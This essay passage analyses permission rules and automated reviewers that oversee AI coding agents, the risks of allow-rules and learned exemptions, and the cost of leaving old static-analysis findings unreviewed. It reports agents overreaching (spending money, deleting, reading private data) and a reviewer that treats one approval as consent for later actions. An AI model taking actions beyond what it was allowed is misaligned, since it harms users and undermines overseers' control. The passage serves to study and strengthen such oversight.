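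Better categories may not be enough. In one arm of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but these participants blocked 39.6% of the assistant's overreach, compared with 59.6% among people who decided on every action.

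The allow-rules caused little of this difference. Of the 148 actions that overreached and still ran, only 15 ran under an allow-rule, and participants approved the other 133 when asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved about two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for people without rules. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some participants for the rules group later instead of assigning them at random.

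### Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside

Auto mode suspends rules that allow any shell command, any code in an interpreter, or any script run through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force, and the actions they allow skip the automated review. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

The suspended rules remain in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches to manual approval for a delicate task, expecting more control, could therefore have Python commands run without a prompt or an automated review. A team that adopts auto mode should delete its old broad rules.

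### A rule can seem safe to everyone who uses it

Suppose an allow-rule lets 80 of one developer's commands run each day without a flag, and 1 in 20,000 of them is dangerous. This rate is a quarter of the one in the earlier worked example because people presumably write rules for commands they consider safe. The developer would average one unseen dangerous command every $20{,}000 / 80 = 250$ days, or about one per working year. After six months without trouble, they would have good reason to think the rule was harmless.

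If 500 developers at a company use the same rule, it suppresses flags on 40,000 commands a day, two of which are dangerous. No individual developer is likely to notice the pattern, so the company has to look for it in everyone's combined records. For this, the agent must log the commands it runs under allow-rules, even though they need no approval.

Bringing back the prompts would be a poor solution. At thirty seconds each, answering them would take each developer 40 minutes a day, or 333 hours a day across the company. If the developers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about one every four days.

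An automated reviewer could do much better. With the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured on real overreach, it would stop, on average, about 1.7 of the two dangerous commands each day. If it also blocked 0.4% of harmless commands, each developer's agent would have to work around a wrong block about once every three days. An allow-rule should therefore remove the prompt but keep the automated review where possible.

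### Learning "normal" from bad behaviour

A team could record a month of agent activity and have software treat similar actions as normal, instead of writing rules by hand, but the software would then also treat any misbehavior in that month as normal. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that training data is rarely free of anomalies, because people usually don't know in advance which records are anomalous.

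*IMPACT* (2026), a study of detectors for measurements taken over time, tested this by adding anomalies until they made up 2% to 10% of the training data. Detectors that treated the added anomalies as normal later accepted similar ones, and performed worse as the contamination increased.

How much contaminated training data harms a detector depends on the method. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a detector for computer logs that did only moderately worse with up to 2% contamination. At 5%, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies found, fell to 62%. *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) found that a spam detector trained on data with 5% contamination still scored a random spam message as more anomalous than a random normal one more than 95% of the time.

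In the worked example, only 0.02% of actions are dangerous, far less than the contamination in these experiments, so a detector that learns overall patterns might be barely affected. A list of everything the agents have done before is more vulnerable, because an action needs to appear only once to be exempt. In 30 days, the agents would take 300,000 actions, about 60 of them dangerous, and all 60 would go on the list.

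The team could instead exempt only actions that occurred at least 20 times. This would keep most isolated accidents off the exempt list, but not bad habits, such as skipping a safety check before every release. Someone should therefore read the list before it takes effect, which is much less work than reading all 300,000 actions.

Learning from past approvals has the same weakness. If reviewers approve 86% of the dangerous commands they see, as Anthropic's testers did, software that treats approval as proof of safety will learn to allow such commands. Anthropic's automated reviewer sometimes made a related error by treating approval of one action as consent to a similar one later.

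A small set of known dangerous commands can reveal some of these problems. *ContraLog* suggests labelling a few anomalies by hand to help set the detector's threshold. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a comparison of eleven detectors, sets thresholds on separate data known to be clean. A team can similarly check its planted tests against its allow-rules and learned exemptions without running the commands. If any test would go through without a flag, the rule or exemption that allows it is too broad.

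### What it costs to limit an allow-rule

The number of extra prompts depends on how the developer works. Suppose ten rules cover the 80 commands silenced each day. The developer works in three projects and starts four sessions a day, and each session uses six of the rules. Two of the rules cover scripts that each change three times a day, and two of the 80 commands are a kind the team never wants to exempt.

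| Limit on the rules | Extra prompts for this developer |
|---|---|
| Expire after 30 days | 10 a month |
| Apply to one project | 20 in total, as the developer approves the rules again in the other two projects |
| Apply to one session | 24 a day |
| Need fresh approval when a script changes | 6 a day |
| Never cover certain categories | 2 a day |

Expiry dates are easy to add but offer little protection, because a rule exempts just as many actions until it expires, and the developer may renew it without thinking. They are more useful for clearing out forgotten rules. A rule that has matched nothing for 30 days can lapse with almost no disruption. When a rule still in use comes up for renewal, the tool could show which commands ran under it.

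Current tools offer limited help with this. Anthropic says Claude Code saves shell rules permanently, and ConLeash can't express a permission such as "allow for today". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents let users change their permissions over time, an option researchers had largely overlooked.

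Limiting a rule to one project also takes little effort, and Claude Code does this by default for shell rules saved from a prompt. Approvals for file edits last only until the session ends. But limiting where a rule applies doesn't necessarily limit what the agent can reach. Li and colleagues describe a rule that allows file searches while the agent works in a sales project. The agent could still search the user's entire home folder unless the rule also restricts the search target.

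Teams can also store allow-rules with a project's code, which gives one person's exemptions to everyone who works on it. Claude Code lists these rules and applies them only after the user agrees to trust the folder. This protects users who read the list, but it adds another prompt that users can click through without reading.

Requiring fresh approval after a script changes addresses the `setup.py` problem. The tool can store a fingerprint of the script with the rule, as a baseline does for code findings, and ask again when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint has to cover any other files the script runs, or the tool will miss changes to them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also ties the user's confirmation to the exact action and the current state of the relevant data, and accepts it only once. This makes sense for a payment, which should not repeat just because someone approved it before.

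Requiring fresh approval whenever code changes could bring back most of the prompts in ordinary coding, because agents constantly edit code and then run it. This requirement is more practical for scripts that rarely change, such as those that release software. Code that the agent is still working on is better run in a sandbox.

If the team chooses them well, categories of action that always need approval, whatever other rules allow, give the most protection for the fewest prompts. Good candidates are actions that delete data permanently, send it outside the company or change the agent's own permissions. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule overrides any allow rule, even a more specific one. Companies can set such rules centrally so that individual developers can't remove them. Claude Code also has some built-in protections. For example, a general allow rule for `find`, which searches for files,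 doesn't cover searches that delete the files they find.

These categories depend on the tool recognising the action. Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command matches the form the agent usually writes, and may miss the same program when the agent runs it another way. For the most serious dangers, the team should also use a sandbox, or give the agent an account without permission to do the damage.

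## Work out what grandfathered findings cost

A grandfathered finding is an old, unresolved one that the baseline hides. Hiding it saves review time immediately, but any damage may come years later or never, so a team can easily overlook the risk. Most old findings probably aren't worth a person's time, but a few are serious, and in 2026 AI systems have made such faults much easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

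### Why old findings usually matter less

In the Google survey described earlier, developers considered 74% of the problems newly reported by the compiler to be real, compared with 21% of those found in existing code. They rated 6% of the compiler's reports critical and none of those in existing code. Sadowski and colleagues call this a survivor effect, because testing and code review have already removed the worst faults. Ordinary use exposes more of them. A developer will fix a fault that crashes a program every morning, so the faults that remain after five years are mostly ones that rarely cause trouble.

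Pugh (2012), who led the development of FindBugs, described the same pattern in slides for a talk. FindBugs had found thousands of genuine coding mistakes at Google, but the mistakes weren't causing problems in production. He argued that a team shouldn't try to fix everything wrong with its code, because engineers' time is limited.

Vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit, also become rarer as code ages. Google (2024) estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. It calculated this from how long vulnerabilities last, without counting them separately in old and new code. If they disappear at a constant rate and last $\lambda$ years on average, then after $t$ years their density has fallen by a factor of

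$$e^{t/\lambda}$$

An average lifetime of 4.1 years, from a study of open-source projects, gives $e^{5/4.1}$, or about 3.4. A lifetime of 2.5 years, in line with what Google observed in Android and the Chromium browser, gives $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

Android's record fits this estimate. Since about 2019, its developers have written more and more new code in languages that prevent memory errors and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and then below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). If the old code had kept producing vulnerabilities at its original rate, the share would probably have fallen much less. But Google was also making the old code safer in other ways, so ageing may not explain the whole decline.

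Old code can contain many of a codebase's vulnerabilities, even at a lower density, because there is so much of it. Suppose that 80% of a codebase is five years old and 20% is new. The old code would contain 54% of the vulnerabilities if it had 3.4 times fewer per line than the new code, and 35% if it had 7.4 times fewer.

### Old code still holds serious faults

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced the origins of 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritised security. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the period began. This old code wasn't unusually bad, since it still made up at least 61% of the lines at the end of the period and its density of reported vulnerabilities was in the middle of the range for the versions studied.

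The old code seemed to improve. Reports of the original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. But progress was slow, since half of those reported took at least 2.6 years to be found. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities by the end, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. Nobody had recorded how hard people were looking, so the fall in reports could partly reflect less searching.

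Researchers have disagreed about whether software becomes safer with age, but later evidence favours improvement, at least for well-maintained projects. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate for long periods. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became more secure with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

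The 4.1-year lifetime in Google's estimate comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). The paper estimates, mostly from the history of code changes, how long 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects existed before someone fixed them. The average lifetime ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in Tcpdump, a program that records network traffic.

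The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a vulnerability's chance of being fixed in the coming year doesn't depend on its age. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, that chance is about 22%, whether the vulnerability is one month or ten years old. Age helps a team estimate how many vulnerabilities to expect in a piece of code, but it is a poor reason to think that a particular one is harmless or will soon go away.

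The average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that this is a good sign of developers clearing old faults faster than they added new ones, because that would have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed the same. Their data also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, some of which may be very old.

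### AI systems are finding decades-old faults

Two discoveries from spring 2026 show why some serious faults stay in code for so long. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. When some data goes missing in transit, the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far outside the valid values that a calculation overflowed, and OpenBSD then treated the same number as both below one limit and above another. It therefore deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

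OpenBSD added this feature in 1998, so the fault was in the code for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Ordinary use would not have revealed it, because normal connections never produce such a range. The survivor effect removes faults that ordinary use triggers but gives little protection against those that only an attacker would trigger.

The other fault was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each frame and used 65,535 to mean "no slice", but a specially made frame could contain enough slices to use that number for a real one. The mistake dated from 2003 and was harmless until a developer reorganised the code in 2010. A reviewer in 2003 could have correctly exempted it, and a baseline might then have kept hiding it after it became dangerous. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the vulnerability critical,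 because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The searches were cheap for security work. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reported a fault in EDK II, an open-source project on which most servers' start-up software is based. According to *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026), maintainers had revised the faulty code four times and security auditors had reviewed it. Google's AI found the same fault independently, so an attacker with a similar model might too. Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

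These examples don't show that old code is more dangerous than new code. Anthropic sells AI models and has reason to publicise its most striking discoveries. The faults also went unnoticed until the models found them, whereas a tool has already reported every grandfathered finding.

A case from October is closer to a grandfathered finding. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* that researchers using an OpenAI model took a two-year-old bug in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and built working attacks from it in two weeks. The bug had stumped human developers. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the discovery one of the most consequential that AI has made in security. Booth (2026) reports in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that details soon leaked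 and attempted attacks surged while researchers rushed to fix the flaw. If a team leaves a bug unfixed because nobody knows how to exploit it, that reason can stop being true within two weeks.

Some known problems remain open even in closely watched software. OpenAI's security model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, and people were publicly discussing a third of them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

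Cheaper discovery therefore probably makes it riskier to leave an old vulnerability in place. Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, but this helps only if they can also fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that by 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 reported vulnerabilities of all severities, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). Many of these reports were recent, so the share fixed will have risen since, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Cheaper discovery makes no difference for findings that give an attacker nothing to exploit, such as a badly named variable.

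### What Google left unreviewed in 2009

During a clean-up week in May 2009, which Google called a Fixit, hundreds of its engineers worked through warnings from FindBugs. The week produced rare figures on how many findings in a backlog people fix.

| | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,473 | – |
| Reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |
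| Not reviewed | 5,519 | – |

If the engineers had reviewed the rest and fixed them at the same rate, they would have made about 890 more fixes:

$$5{,}519 \times \frac{640}{3{,}954} \approx 893$$

The true number could be much lower. Pugh says the week covered 4,000 issues from the bug patterns most relevant to Google, so the engineers probably started with the most promising warnings. An event with hundreds of participants may also produce more fixes than the same warnings would get in an ordinary week.

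It could also be higher. Pugh counts more than 600 fixed bugs, in line with the table, but also reports that more than 1,500 issues disappeared from the code within several days. Perhaps one fix often removed several warnings, or engineers corrected some problems without filing a report. If 1,500 is the better count, the unreviewed warnings would have led to about 2,100 corrections.

Neither count shows how many faults would have done damage. In 81% of their reviews, engineers said the problem must or should be fixed, yet Google fixed only 16% of the warnings reviewed. Some of the rest may have needed more work than engineers could do in a week. But Sadowski and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction weren't important enough to fix, so the number of real faults in a backlog is a poor guide to the harm of ignoring it.

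### When an old finding is worth reviewing

Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, divide FindBugs warnings into false positives, trivial bugs and serious bugs. A team needs the same distinction to decide what to review, because a finding can be real without being harmful. An old finding is worth reviewing when

$$P(\text{real}) \times P(\text{harm if real}) \times \text{loss} > \text{cost of review}$$

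The Fixit's 16% can stand in for the chance that a finding is real. Suppose that a real fault has a 5% chance of causing harm and that a review costs $25, or fifteen minutes at $100 an hour. Both of these figures are assumptions. The finding is then worth reviewing if the harm would cost more than

$$\frac{\$25}{0.16 \times 0.05} = \$3{,}125$$

At these rates, reviewing all 5,519 remaining warnings would cost about $138,000. It would lead to about 890 fixes and prevent about 45 cases of harm, or roughly $3,100 per case prevented. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

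| Change to the example | Loss above which review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | about $3,100 |
| 44% of findings are real, the share that led to bug reports | about $1,100 |
| Chance of harm is 1% | about $15,600 |
| Chance of harm is 15% | about $1,000 |
| Review costs $2 | $250 |
| Each real fault also costs $200 to fix | about $7,100 |

The chance of harm has a large effect and is the hardest input to measure. It also needs a stated time period. If the chance is 5% a year and stays constant, it reaches about 23% over five years, and the threshold falls to about $690. So a finding that a team can safely leave for a year may be too risky to exempt forever. Cheaper AI tools can raise the chance of harm by helping attackers and lower the cost of review by helping the team. Both changes make more old findings worth reviewing.

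Comparing the average finding with a single threshold is of little use because findings vary so much in cost. In the small web shop described earlier, a fault that lets strangers run commands on the server could easily cost more than $3,100, while a warning about a variable's name could hardly cost anything. The team can make one estimate for each rule, rather than for each of thousands of findings, and raise it for code that handles outside data or runs with special privileges.

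For an agent's past actions, the rule must also include the chance that a review can still prevent the damage. If an agent deleted the only copy of a file six months ago, a reviewer can do little about it now. But a password that it posted publicly remains dangerous until someone changes it. In the earlier example, a new flag was worth checking if the potential damage exceeded about $230. If reviewing old flags could still prevent the damage in only a fifth of cases, that threshold would rise to about $1,150. A team with a backlog of flags should therefore start with leaks, changed permissions and other actions whose effects continue.

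### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

People tend to expect less harm from a known problem each time it does no damage. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how this can go wrong. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

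In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how NASA gradually came to accept foam strikes. The original design requirements did not allow the external fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which there were images. All of those missions before Columbia's last flight had returned safely, and managers increasingly treated the damage as something to repair between flights instead of a threat to the crew.

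In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck one of the booster rockets during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part as an in-flight anomaly. This time, managers decided against that classification and asked for a study of the cause. They let the study's deadline slip until after Columbia's flight.

Foam had come off that part of the tank on at least six earlier missions without disaster, but six safe returns are weak evidence that losing foam was safe. If the foam loss had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle each time, all six missions would still have ended safely about 5% of the time. The safe returns also gave no information about why the foam came off or how hard a larger piece could hit the wing.

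NASA at least kept recording the strikes, but a baseline can hide a repeated problem completely, giving people even less reason to reconsider it. A team should keep counting how often an exempted problem recurs and review the exemption after any near miss. It should also record whether it exempted the finding because someone understood why it was harmless or only because nothing had happened so far.

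One accident can't show how often accepted problems end in disaster. Investigators studied the foam because it destroyed a shuttle, but organisations also accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone. The case is a reason to check the evidence behind an exemption, especially when the possible loss is very large, but it doesn't justify reviewing every old warning.

### Ways to clear a backlog

Google's most thorough method is to fix every existing instance of a problem before enforcing a check for it. The team behind Error Prone, a tool that adds checks to Google's Java compiler, runs a new check on the whole codebase and generates suggested fixes. Another tool splits these into small changes, tests them and sends each one to the developers who own the code. Once the owners approve all the fixes, the team turns the check into a compiler error. Google then needs no baseline to hide old findings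 for that check, because none remain.

Google surveyed developers who had received such fixes for code already in the codebase. Of these, 57% were happy to get one, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively, for example because it created busywork. Developers who received these fixes considered only 21% of the problems real, so many evidently didn't mind fixing something unimportant when a tool had done most of the work. The survey doesn't show that the fixes prevented much harm.

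This method needs a check that is almost never wrong and a fix that software can apply mechanically. Some serious problems require developers to restructure the code, which Google considers infeasible across its whole codebase. Google shows findings for these problems in code review to prevent new cases, and leaves the old cases in place. A team most needs the break-even rule for these old cases.

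Fixing events suit problems that need human judgement. Facebook holds them periodically to work through Infer's findings, although most of Infer's benefit comes from its comments on new code changes. Google's Fixit cleared many findings in a few days but left more than half of the warnings unreviewed. A team can get more from an event by choosing the findings with the largest possible losses in advance, instead of letting people pick the easiest ones. It should also reserve time afterwards for fixes that take longer than a week.

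Reviewing a random sample can show whether clearing the whole backlog is worthwhile. Suppose a team reviews 200 of the 5,519 remaining warnings, chosen at random, and finds 10 worth fixing. At $25 per review, the sample would cost $5,000. The estimated share worth fixing is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%, so the whole backlog would contain between about 130 and 500 warnings worth fixing. The Fixit's rate of 16% is well above that interval, so it wouldn't apply to this backlog.

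A sample is much less informative about rare disasters. If none of the 200 findings were serious, the team could be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of the backlog was serious, but that could still mean 82 serious faults. The team should sample much more heavily from the rules whose violations are most dangerous, or review all of those rules' findings.

An AI system could review all 5,519 warnings in the backlog for about $11,000, assuming $2 each, compared with $138,000 for human reviewers. If it referred a fifth of them to people, checking those would cost another $28,000. A team could adapt the procedure Carlini and colleagues use, in which one agent tries to reproduce each suspected fault by running the program, and another then judges whether the resulting report is real and important.

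The published results are encouraging about false alarms. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 suspected vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model rated serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as serious, so more than a quarter were real but overrated. However, the model found these itself; they were not warnings from an ordinary analyser. Memory faults like those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are also unusually easy to confirm, because a tool can detect the error when the program runs, whereas a missing permission check may produce no visible error.

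The results also don't show how many real faults the model would wrongly dismiss, which matters more when a team uses it to clear a backlog. A team could estimate this with little work by testing the model on past reviews. A team in Google's position could give it the original versions of the 3,954 warnings that engineers had reviewed. If the model dismissed 64 of the 640 that they later fixed, the team should expect it to miss about 10% of the remaining real faults, or about 90 of the estimated 890. For severe problems, a person could also check a sample of the dismissals.

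Faster review helps only as far as the team can keep up with repairs. At 20 fixes a week, 890 fixes would take about 45 weeks. Companies may make repairs faster than the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports, because companies control their own code. They used Anthropic's code-scanning product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its public beta launch. A team that can't fix findings that quickly should keep the confirmed ones visible, ranked by possible loss, and temporarily restrict the most dangerous code, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. Returning confirmed findings to the baseline would hide faults the team knows are real.
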